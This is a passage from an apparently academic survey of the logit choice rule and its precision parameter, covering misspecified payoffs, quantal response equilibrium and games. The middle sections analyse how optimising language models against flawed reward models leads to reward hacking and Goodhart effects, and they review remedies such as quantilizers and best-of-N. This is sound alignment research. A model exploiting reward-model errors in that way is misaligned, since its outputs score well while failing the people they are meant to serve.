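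A lower λ cannot explain all of the improvement, because lowering λ leaves the most probable option unchanged and so cannot affect accuracy. The protection also changed the weights relative to each other. In Singapore, the weight of time on the bus fell from 1.6 to 0.7 times that of walking time with ρ = 0.3. In Switzerland, the best setting for accuracy gave train fares a slightly positive weight, as if passengers preferred to pay more. Such weights are not a reliable measure of how people trade time against money.

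### Re-estimating precision while watching a person

A robot that moves among people must forecast where someone will walk without first collecting a large dataset. In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed treating a pedestrian's λ as unknown and updating the robot's beliefs about it after every step. David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues described the method more fully in 2020.

Suppose that in the robot's model, the person's payoff is 1 higher for walking straight on than for turning aside. The robot initially assigns 90% probability to λ = 5 and 10% to λ = 0. The person turns aside with probability 0.7% under λ = 5 and 50% under λ = 0, so the robot's forecast for turning aside is 5.6%. If she turns aside, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of λ = 5 to 11%, and the forecast for the next step rises to 45%. If she turns aside again, the forecast rises to 49.9%. With λ fixed at 5, the forecast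 would still be 0.7%, and the robot might drive into her path.

The robot has learned that its payoff model explains her behaviour badly, but not what is wrong with the model. She may be walking around a spill that the robot doesn't know about, in which case she will turn aside nearly every time. But because λ cannot be negative, the robot's forecast of the probability that she turns aside never rises above 50%. That is enough if the robot only has to keep clear of both paths, although doing so may mean a long detour or a stop.

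A run of successful forecasts also delays the correction. If the person first walks straight on five times, the predicted probability that she turns aside drops to 0.8%. It rises to only 11% after her first turn and to 48% after her second. A designer can shorten the delay by assuming that λ may change from one step to the next, but this makes the forecasts less confident when the payoff model is right.

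Andreea Bobu and colleagues later applied the idea to robots that learn from people's demonstrations and physical corrections. If a correction doesn't look sensible under any goal the robot can represent, the robot estimates a low λ and learns little from the correction. In 2022, Ran Tian and colleagues combined the approach with game theory to predict the behaviour of people who react to a robot's movements.

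### Errors for particular people

Critics of the econometric view object that a forecast can be right on average and wrong for nearly everyone. The analyst who fitted λ = 0.45 predicts that each commuter takes the train with probability 61.1%, which is 34 percentage points too low for those near the station and 34 points too high for the others. He also mispredicts how each group would respond to a small discount. If the railway offers it only to people who live far from the station, their use of the train will rise by almost twice as much as he predicts. If it offers the discount only to those nearby, their use will rise by less than half as much as he predicts.

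Cramer's simulations show the same loss. In the one sample he describes in detail, leaving out X₂ reduced the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities from 0.35 to 0.17. It also reduced the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices from 67% to 56%.

A defender can answer that no method could do better without data on X₂, and that the fitted model at least makes no confident but wrong forecasts, whereas setting λ = 1 with the same payoffs would produce some. That answer is convincing for forecasts of total demand, but weaker when someone uses the forecasts to decide whom to treat differently, because the errors are not random across people.

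### Moving a fitted precision to a new setting

The fitted λ reflects the unobserved variation in one set of choices, so it may be wrong for another. If the railway improves the train by 2 for all commuters, the average gap becomes 3 and the share taking the train rises to 86.2%, but the analyst predicts 79.4% with λ = 0.45. In a different town where every commuter has a gap of exactly 1, the correct share is 73.1%, but he would predict 61.1% with the same λ. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, warns that estimates from samples with different amounts of unobserved variation are not directly comparable.

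Changes in the scale of the payoffs cause a further problem, which Nathaniel Wilcox (2011) and Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester (2018) studied for choices between gambles. Economists often set the utility of an amount of money x to x^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means more aversion to risk. Suppose a person can choose between 4 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 1 or 10. At r = 2 the utility of x is −1/x, so the certain amount has a utility of −0.25 and the gamble has an average utility of −0.55. With λ = 5 she takes the certain amount 82% of the time. At r = 10 she is more averse to risk, but the gap in utility shrinks from 0.30 to 0.056, and she takes the certain amount only 57% of the time.

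The model thus predicts that an extremely cautious person will gamble more often than a moderately cautious one, because raising r compresses the whole utility scale while λ stays the same. An analyst who fits r and λ to such choices may therefore mistake extreme caution for indifference. To correct this, Wilcox rescales the utilities in each choice by the distance between the best and the worst outcome on offer. The gaps then become 0.33 and 0.50, and the probabilities of taking the certain amount become 84% and 92%, so the more cautious person gambles less often.

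Helzner takes both warnings into account in a study of two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model chose insurance claims to investigate in one task and gambles on urns, some with unknown contents, in another. Helzner ran both tasks at five sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks each next token. At each temperature, a model made about 300 choices from menus of two to four items. He then fitted λ, beliefs and utilities jointly to the choices, scaling the utilities so that the worst outcome in each task is worth 0 and the best 1.

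The table shows how much the fitted λ changed per unit of sampling temperature, with 90% credible intervals.

| Language model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's precision clearly fell as the sampling temperature rose, but the results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that in the insurance task he could have reliably detected only a slope of about 36 or more, so he might have missed a decline as steep as GPT-4o's.

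Values of λ are hard to compare between the tasks. Before fitting, Helzner looked for a range of λ at which simulated agents would pick the best item roughly 77% of the time. The median λ required was about 20 for the insurance claims and 33 for the gambles. The typical gap between the best and worst items on a menu was roughly 0.19 for the claims and 0.11 for the gambles, so λ times the gap is 3.8 and 3.6. The two values of λ describe almost the same sharpness of choice, and using 33 for the claims would predict much more decisive choices. Helzner therefore compares λ only within a task and declines to rank the models by how rational they are.

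Sometimes an analyst can correct the scale without new data on the choices he wants to predict. Xiong, Talluri and Wang (2026), in *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice*, consider a shop that records only sales and borrows a forecast, made for another market, of how many visitors buy nothing. They assume that the log-odds in this forecast differ from the correct ones only by a constant shift, a constant scale and noise. Under the logit rule, the correct log-odds of buying nothing equal the payoff of buying nothing minus log Σ_i exp(u_i), where the sum runs over the products on offer and λ is 1. If a better range of products raises that logarithm by 1, the log-odds must fall by 1. If the borrowed forecast falls by only 0.5, its scale is half what it should be. The correction works only if the same scale applies to every range of products and every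 kind of customer. That is doubtful when the two markets differ in ways the analyst cannot observe.

### Noise that can explain anything

An analyst with more freedom to choose the noise can account for more payoff error, but his model predicts less. Quantal response equilibrium generalises the logit equilibrium by allowing other distributions of the payoff shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that, without strong assumptions about these distributions, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game.

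Suppose, for example, that the commuter values the train at 2 and the bus at 1 but takes the bus nine days in ten. The model fits her behaviour perfectly if the shock to the bus exceeds the shock to the train by 1.1 on nine days in ten and falls short of it by 9.9 on the tenth. The difference between the shocks still averages zero. We could fit any other frequency in the same way.

The logit rule does not have this freedom, because its only free parameter is λ, and no value of λ gives the bus a probability above one half. Haile and colleagues' result therefore weakens the econometric view only when its defenders respond to a poor fit by changing the distribution of the noise.

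Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, describe how the result led to two versions of the concept. The structural version keeps McFadden's payoff shocks. The regular version, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed in response in 2005, restricts the choice probabilities directly. Raising an option's payoff must make it more likely to be chosen, and an option with a higher expected payoff must be more likely to be chosen than one with a lower expected payoff. The commuter who takes the bus nine days in ten violates the second condition, so data can refute the regular version.

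The reply preserves the theory's content but makes the theory less tolerant of payoff errors. The regular version can still allow for errors that don't change how the options rank. But if an analyst's estimates rank two options wrongly, people who respond sensibly to the true payoffs will appear to break the second condition, and their choices will count as evidence against the model.

Observing several games can also make the structural version testable, if the distribution of the shocks stays the same when the payoffs change. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, base their test on a property of every such model. The choice probabilities are the slopes of a convex function, namely the expected value of the best total of payoff and shock. For two games with expected payoffs u and u′ and choice probabilities p and p′, this implies

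Σ_i (u′_i − u_i)(p′_i − p_i) ≥ 0.

So people must, on balance, move towards the options whose payoffs have risen. Longer sequences of games give further inequalities, and none of them depends on the shape of the noise.

Melo and colleagues tested these inequalities on 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played card-matching games with three cards and new opponents in each round. The four games differed only in the row player's payoffs. The researchers clearly rejected quantal response when they pooled all the players, but when they tested each student separately, they failed to reject it for more than half. One explanation is that people differ, so each may follow a quantal response rule even though the average does not.

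The individual results are weak support, however. In two of the three sessions, each student played only two games, 20 times each, and a frequency of one third estimated from 20 rounds has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The rejection has a weakness too, because the test also assumes that players are risk-neutral and that the noise is the same in every game. Some researchers let λ differ between games, and the test might not reject their models.

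The pooled frequencies are also evidence about the regular version. In the fourth game, one of the row player's three cards would have earned the most against the column players' actual choices, an average of 19.7 points, but row players chose it only 22% of the time. They chose another card 47% of the time, though it would have averaged only 17.8 points. If the payoffs are the points, no logit rule fits these choices, because at every λ it makes the card with the higher average at least as likely to be chosen as the other. But the card with the higher average paid the minimum of 10 points in 51% of cases, compared with 37% for the card chosen more often. If the students disliked that risk, the points were a poor estimate of what they valued, and the error is in the payoffs that Melo and colleagues assumed.

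## Whether a few options are badly overestimated

The limits on forecast error and lost payoff that support random choice all grow with the error spread Δ, so a single very large overestimate makes them too loose to be useful, even if the other estimates are good. Much of the disagreement about the logit rule therefore concerns whether large errors occur and how the rule treats them.

### One rare option

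Suppose all options are equally good, but an agent overestimates the payoff of one of them by e. If that option has a reference probability of q, the logit rule multiplies its odds by exp(λe), so the agent chooses it with probability

q exp(λe) / (1 − q + q exp(λe)).

The probability that the agent picks the overestimated option reaches one half when λe is about ln(1/q), which is 13.8 for an option with a reference probability of one in a million. This requires an overestimate of 13.8 if λ = 1, but only 1.4 if λ = 10. The probability rises sharply around this point, from 2.2% when λe is 10 to 98.5% when λe is 18. If the option's true payoff is lower than the others' by g, the overestimate must be g + 13.8/λ for the probability to reach one half.

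A test on ordinary options would probably miss such an error. If someone checks the estimates for 10,000 options drawn from the reference distribution, the overrated option has only a 1% chance of being among them. Even if they checked every option, the average error, weighted by reference probability, would be only 0.000014 when λ = 1 and e = 13.8.

The approximations for small errors fail here as well. The option's probability rises by 50 percentage points, but the first-order approximation, λqe, gives a rise of only 0.0014 points. The variance approximation gives 0.0001 for the KL divergence of the true distribution from the distorted one, but the exact value is 0.69. It is too low because it leaves out powers of the error above the second. Expanding q exp(λe) gives the terms q(λe)^k/k!, which equal 0.0001 for k = 2 but 0.11 for k = 13.

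*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Their reference probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated payoff is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the score on a spurious feature, which the third answer has. Suppose its spurious score is 1 and the others' are 0, so the estimates are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. As λ increases from 0 to 11, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82, because the estimates rank the two common answers correctly. It then drops to 0.65 at λ = 32 and falls toward 0.4 as the third answer's probability approaches 1.

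The same estimates thus help at a moderate λ but do harm at a high one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that estimates must both fit the observed comparisons well and be reliable for the options that optimisation will lead to, which may be far from those that people have compared.

### Many options with random errors

Errors on many options can be much less harmful than one large error. Suppose there are n options, equally likely under the reference distribution, and the error in each estimate is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The logit rule multiplies the density of the errors, exp(−e²/(2s²)), by exp(λe). Completing the square gives

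exp(−e²/(2s²) + λe) = exp(λ²s²/2) · exp(−(e − λs²)²/(2s²)).

The errors of the chosen options are therefore still normal with standard deviation s, but their mean is λs² instead of zero, so the agent overestimates the options it chooses by λs² on average.

If the errors are independent of the true payoffs, this does not lower the average true payoff of the chosen option. An option with true payoff v and error e has weight exp(λv)·exp(λe), and the second factor has the same average at every v. For example, if the true payoffs and the errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ = 1, the chosen option has an average estimated payoff of 2 and an average true payoff of 1. With perfect estimates, its average true payoff would also be 1.

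This is consistent with the earlier result that random errors pull the commuter's probabilities towards one half. The commuter has only two options, so each error also has a large effect on the denominator of the rule. With a million options, the errors nearly average out in the denominator, as long as no single option makes up much of the sum.

Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, worked out when a few options begin to dominate. He was studying disordered magnets, whose possible states have random energies. A low energy corresponds to a high payoff, and the temperature is 1/λ. His argument starts by counting the options at each level. If the estimated payoffs are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the number of options near x is roughly n exp(−x²/(2σ²)). This falls below one when x exceeds σ√(2 ln n), so there are almost certainly no options with higher estimates. But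 by the calculation above, the logit rule mostly selects options with estimates near λσ². If λσ² is larger than σ√(2 ln n), no such options exist, and choice concentrates on the few highest estimates. The threshold is therefore

λσ = √(2 ln n),

which is 5.3 for a million options. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) suggests another way to find it, which is to ask when the expected sum of all the weights grows only as fast as the largest weight. The expected sum is n exp(λ²σ²/2) and the largest weight is about exp(λσ√(2 ln n)). Their logarithms differ by (λσ − √(2 ln n))²/2, which is zero exactly at the threshold.

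Physicists call this freezing or condensation. With a million options and λσ = 2, two agents using the same estimates would make the same choice about once in 18,000 attempts. Above the threshold, they agree with probability roughly 1 − √(2 ln n)/(λσ), which is about one half when λσ is 10.5. This formula follows from the distribution of the shares. *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy* (2026) derives that distribution for a model with correlated payoffs, so condensation does not require independent payoffs.

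Whether choice condenses onto a few options depends on the shape of the errors' distribution. *Contributions to Random Energy Models* (2007) considers 2^N options, each of which loses one point with probability p in each of N independent trials. Choice condenses only if p is above one half. At a lower p, the expected number of options that lose no points is (2(1 − p))^N, which grows with N, so many options tie for best and choice remains spread over them at every λ.

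Condensation changes how much random errors reduce the agent's payoff. Suppose again that both the true payoffs and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so that σ is 1.41 and the threshold is at λ = 3.7. An agent that always picks the highest of a million estimates gets an option with an estimated payoff of about 6.9, since the highest of a million normal draws is on average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Half of that is error, so the option's true payoff is about 3.4, compared with 4.9 if the estimates were perfect. Independent normal errors therefore limit how much the agent can gain by raising λ, but they never make its choices worse than random ones.

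### Heavy-tailed errors

This reassuring result depends on the tails of the error distribution. The probability that an error exceeds x falls faster than exponentially if the error is normal, but more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed. A standard heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is 1.7. The largest of a million such errors is typically about 100, so if all the options are equally good, one of them can take half the choices at λ = 0.14. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, condensation starts at λ = 3.0. Adding options raises the threshold for normal errors, to 4.3 with a trillion options, but lowers it for heavy-tailed errors, to 0.003 for the t distribution with the same number of options.

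*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed errors could affect a language model trained from human feedback. The estimated reward U is the true payoff V plus an error X, and the reference distribution is a base model. Developers hope the KL penalty will keep the model's output close to the kind of text for which the estimates are reliable.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty cannot guarantee this. If U is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite mean, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. One can be constructed by raising the total probability of all texts with rewards above a high level t to c/t, where c is fixed. This raises the average reward by at least about c, while the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm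 grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the divergence does not shrink.

Suppose the reward has the t distribution above. Giving a total probability of 0.001 to rewards over 10,000 raises the average by 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Giving a total probability of 0.00001 to rewards over a million raises it by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the reward were normal with the same standard deviation s, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most 0.34, because the average of a normal reward can rise by at most s√(2KL). This bound follows from the earlier inequality λE_p[U] − KL(p‖q) ≤ log E_q[exp(λU)] when we choose the best λ. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed quantity, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average.

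Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to models that write one token at a time. The reward depends only on the finished text, and each choice of token leads to a known next state, so a model can reproduce any distribution over whole texts by choosing its tokens with the right probabilities. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true payoff is light-tailed, the estimated reward can therefore grow without limit while the true payoff stays no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

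The result shows which distributions the penalty permits, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues note that the distributions they construct are only one family that scores highly. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might also increase the true payoff. But many developers adjust λ during training to hold the divergence near a target. In that case, Kwa and colleagues expect the true payoff to end up close to the base model's, because once the average reward is large, making rare errors more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

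The results are better for light tails. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true payoff grows without limit as λ increases. The normal example above meets these conditions, except that it has a million options and this result assumes an unlimited number.

Two further theorems show that the problem is not specific to the KL penalty. They replace the logit rule with an agent that picks at random among all options whose estimate is above a threshold t. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true payoff, raising t eventually brings no benefit, because nearly every option above a very high threshold is there because of an extreme error. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true payoff grows without limit as t rises.

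All the positive results assume that the error is independent of the true payoff, V. Unbiased estimates are not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The estimates are right on average at every value of V, and no error is heavy-tailed. But an estimate of 10 or more almost always belongs to an option with V below 1 and an error above 9, because a true payoff of 10 is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true payoff of the options above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because among the options with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. With either limit, stricter selection soon stops raising the average true payoff.

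### Errors in reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the reward distributions of two reward models available in 2024, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia rewards and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts looked approximately normal. The shape of Starling's reward distribution for random tokens was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

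Sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same divergence, a model could choose only from texts whose rewards rank in the top 1 in 600,000. The sequences found were therefore far too improbable, and their rewards too low, for the catastrophic construction to work.

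This evidence covers only total rewards, from which Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to show what rewards one-in-a-million texts receive, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. Its experiments deliberately add heavy tails to the rewards, so they do not show that such tails occur naturally.

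Reward models still cause problems. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against learned rewards and scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how the two scores diverged for every size of reward model tested, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N selection, where the user generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. With enough optimisation, the separate score began to fall while the learned reward kept rising.

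Kwa and colleagues suggest that this can happen even with light tails because the errors depend on the true payoff. Training for a high reward may produce features that the reward model scores highly but people do not like, as with the spurious feature in the example with three answers. They mention other possible explanations, including heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used. If the errors do depend on the true payoff, evidence of light tails is not enough to justify the logit rule, because moderate errors that favour bad answers can also reverse the benefit of optimisation.

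According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation has appeared across training methods and model sizes, sometimes within the first pass through the training data. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Retraining would presumably help with errors that the trained model exploits often, because its new answers would include examples for people to correct. An error that it exploits once in a million answers would rarely show up.

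### Limiting how much a rare option can gain

Several remedies limit how far a rule can raise any option's probability above its reference probability. To compare them, suppose that most options are worth 0, but a good option with a reference probability of 0.1% is worth 1. Another option, with a reference probability of one in a million, is worth 0 but has an estimated payoff of 3. All other estimates are correct.

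| Rule | Overrated option's share of choices | Good option's share of choices | Largest factor by which the rule can raise a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Logit, λ = 4.4 | 33% | 5% | None without a limit on the estimates |
| Logit, λ = 10, estimates capped at 1 | 0.1% | 95.6% | 22,026 |
| Best of 3,000 | 0.3% | 94.7% | 3,000 |
| Smoothed best of 3,000, λ = 10 | 0.3% | 90% | 3,000 |
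| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Under the plain logit rule, the good option's share here never exceeds about 5%, whatever the value of λ. As λ rises, the agent goes from mostly picking ordinary options to mostly picking the overrated one.

**Bounded rewards.** If all estimates lie between 0 and B, the logit rule cannot raise any option's probability by more than a factor of exp(λB). This limits the harm from a rare option as long as λB is well below ln(1/q). Capping the estimates never makes them less accurate when the true payoffs also lie in this range, but it can introduce error when they do not. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to an enormous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip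 each change in score to between −1 and 1.

Changing the penalty instead of the reward is another way to protect against heavy tails. The 2026 paper on heavy-tailed rewards penalises Rényi divergences, which respond more strongly than KL divergence to large probability ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average probability ratio under the new distribution. In the example where a total probability of 0.001 goes to rewards over 10,000, it is 13.7, while the KL divergence is 0.02. As the construction moves further into the tail, the Rényi divergence increases and the KL divergence falls.

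**Best-of-N selection and its smoothed version.** Best-of-N cannot choose an option that is not among its N samples, so it raises no option's probability by more than a factor of N, however wrong the estimate. A one-in-a-million option has at most a 0.01% chance of winning with N = 100, but if its estimate is the highest, it wins 63% of the time when N is a million. In the smoothed version, the agent draws N options and then applies the logit rule to them. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the reference distribution is at most

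log( N / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−λR)) ).

This is close to log(N) when λ is high and to λR when N is large. The expression inside the logarithm also limits the factor by which any option's probability can grow, because no sample can have more than 1/(1 + (N − 1)exp(−λR)) of the weight. For N = 100 and λR = 5, this limit is about 60, which is lower than both N and exp(λR) ≈ 148.

Aminian and colleagues also derive limits on how far each method falls short of the best true payoff. The limit for best-of-N depends on the largest error on any option. The limit for the smoothed version depends on an average of the squared errors that gives more weight to large errors as λ rises. If a one-in-a-million option is overrated by 1 and all the other estimates are correct, this average is 0.000002 at λ = 1 and 0.31 at λ = 20.

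However, these limits can be uninformative for rare errors. They multiply the square root of the average by a factor that includes 1/√q, where q is the total reference probability of the options with the highest estimate. If the only such option has a probability of one in a million, this factor is at least 1,000. Even at λ = 1, the limit is larger than 1, which is the whole range of payoffs if R = 1. Best-of-N cannot choose an option it has not sampled, which gives much better protection in this case.

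Aminian and colleagues had a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, answer prompts designed to test for harmful responses, and had another language model judge the answers. With a weak reward model, the quality of best-of-N fell when N was large, and smoothing reduced this decline. The table above shows why smoothing does not always help. When one option's estimate is far above all the others, the logit rule almost always picks that option from the sample, just as best-of-N does.

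Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer for agents whose payoff function leaves out something important (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process. A quantilizer ranks options by estimated payoff and draws from the top fraction f of the reference distribution, keeping their relative probabilities. No option becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference distribution.

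Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out Taylor's guarantee. Suppose each option has a hidden cost of at least zero, and the average cost under the reference distribution is k. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/f times as likely as it is under that distribution, so its average cost is at most k/f. For example, if f = 1% and k = 0.001, its average cost is at most 0.1. The bound holds for any distribution of costs with a finite average, including heavy-tailed ones. By the same reasoning, the average cost of best-of-N is at most Nk.

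Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee when only the average hidden cost is known. An adversary would put all the cost on the option whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor. To guard against this, the agent should limit that factor to some 1/f and maximize estimated payoff within the limit. A quantilizer does this by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked options by the full factor and dropping the rest.

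The guarantee weakens if the estimates can also be too low. Suppose 1% of options have a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other 99% have a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden cost is 0.1, so the simple formula with f = 1% would limit the loss to 10. But if the costly options have the highest estimates, the quantilizer chooses only those and loses 1,000. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden benefit is at most c by adding (1 − f)c/f to the limit, which raises it to 1,000 here. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only copying the reference distribution has a guarantee.

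Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the reference distribution and a deliberately flawed reward. In one task, the agent had to move a hopping robot forward, but its reward measured how far the robot leaned. On all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the flawed reward scored highly on it but performed badly at the task itself, and the quantilizers did better. But only the quantilizer with f = 1% on the hopping task did substantially better than imitating all the recordings. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. The pinball data contained just 380 recordings, so the top 1% is only about four, which is very few to learn from.

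### Good options that are rare

Any limit on how much probability a rare option can gain also applies to excellent rare options. In the table, the remedies work well because the good option is a thousand times as common as the overrated one. If both had a reference probability of one in a million, sampling enough options to find the good one would usually turn up the overrated one too. A user of best-of-N therefore needs a reference distribution that makes good options much more likely than overrated ones.

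*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average of 1/P over prompts, where P is the reference probability of producing an optimal response. With accurate rewards, the probability that best-of-N fails to find an optimal response is at most this average divided by N. For example, if the average is 6, 600 samples keep the chance of failure to at most 1%.

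Huang and colleagues show that training can destroy good coverage even when the rewards are exactly right. In the basic method, an option's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its payoff advantage over the current average. Suppose three options have payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 16.7%, 70% and 13.3%. The best option's score rises at a rate of 0.034 and the second's at 0.072, because the second is more common. The average rate, weighted by probability, is 0.042. The best option's score rises more slowly than this, so the option becomes less likely even though the average payoff is increasing. They also construct a case where 1/P starts no higher than 6, but the best response becomes exponentially rare before training recovers. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this.

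The failure comes from the training process, not the logit rule. Raising λ changes each option's probability at a rate equal to p_i times the option's advantage over the average payoff, so the best option always becomes more likely. Huang and colleagues recommend taking a series of small steps, each with a strong penalty, and resetting the reference distribution to the current model after each step. They prove that several methods of this kind reach nearly optimal performance with an amount of data and computation that depends on the original model's coverage.

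Resets are riskier when the estimated payoffs contain errors. Each exact round multiplies an option's weight by exp(λu), where u is its estimated payoff, so T rounds with resets have the same effect as one round with λ multiplied by T. Suppose λ = 1 and an option that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen has its payoff overestimated by 2. One round raises that chance to only about seven in a million. After seven rounds with resets, the overestimate has multiplied the option's weight by exp(14), and its chance of being chosen is 55%.

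## Payoff errors in games

In a game, a player's payoffs depend on what the other players do. An error that makes one player choose an option more often also changes everyone else's payoffs, and their responses then change the first player's payoffs. The limits on probability changes in the earlier sections cover only the first player's initial change, before the others respond.

In a logit equilibrium, every player follows the logit rule given the others' actual choice probabilities. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 and proved that every finite game has at least one logit equilibrium at any precision λ, as Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) report in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if we calculate payoffs from its probabilities and apply the logit rule to those payoffs, we get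 the same probabilities back.

### Direct effect and feedback

Suppose the railway and the bus company each run more services when they have more passengers. Every commuter values the train at a(2x − 1) + h more than the bus, where x is the share of commuters who take the train, a measures how much popularity matters, and h is the train's advantage when the commuters divide equally. In a logit equilibrium,

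x = σ(λ(a(2x − 1) + h)),

where σ is again the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If h is zero, x = 1/2 is an equilibrium.

Let λ = 1 and a = 1.8, and suppose an analyst overestimates h by 0.02. If commuters' payoffs did not depend on each other's choices, the forecast would rise by 0.02/4, or half a percentage point. But the extra half point of passengers makes the train more attractive by 2a × 0.005, or 0.018, which raises the forecast by a further 0.45 points. Each further round adds nine tenths as much as the one before, so the total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5 points. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.8 points.

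The same result follows from differentiating the equation. A small change in h changes x directly by λx(1 − x) times the change in h, and

total effect = direct effect / (1 − q), where q = 2aλx(1 − x).

The feedback q is how much the commuters' responses raise x when x rises by one unit. If commuters dislike crowds, a and q are negative, and their responses reduce the effect of the error. The table shows how far an error of 0.02 moves the predicted share when λ = 1.

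| a | Feedback q | Change in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.26 points |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 points |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 points |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 1 | 15.2 points |

When q equals 1, the formula gives an infinite effect because it leaves out the curvature of σ. The actual effect is roughly proportional to the cube root of the error, so an error one-eighth as large still has half the effect.

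If the commuters themselves overrate the train, the error is amplified only if many of them make it. A single commuter who overrates the train by 0.02 takes it half a percentage point more often, and nobody else's payoffs change noticeably. If 10% of commuters make this mistake, the overall share taking the train rises by half a percentage point, and even commuters who judge the train correctly take it 0.45 percentage points more often. Errors that average zero across the population have no first-order effect on the overall share.

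### Several equilibria

If λa exceeds 2, the feedback at x = 1/2 is above 1 and the game with h = 0 has three equilibria. With λ = 1 and a = 2.2, they are at 25%, 50% and 75%. The middle one is unstable, because any small departure from it grows.

An analyst then needs a rule for choosing between the equilibria. Wright and Leyton-Brown use the standard one, which starts at λ = 0, where the equilibrium is unique, and traces it continuously as λ rises. This path, the principal branch, leads to about 75% if h is 0.001 and to about 25% if h is −0.001. An error of 0.002 in h can therefore move the forecast by about 50 percentage points, although it would change a commuter's choice probability by at most 0.05 percentage points if the others' behaviour stayed the same.

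Choosing the equilibrium closest to current behaviour is safer in this case, but it can still fail because the lower equilibrium disappears when h rises above 0.041. Suppose h is really 0.04 and 33% of commuters now take the train in a town where most people have always taken the bus. An analyst who estimates h at 0.042 will find no equilibrium near 33% and will predict that 79% of commuters end up taking the train.

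### Matching pennies

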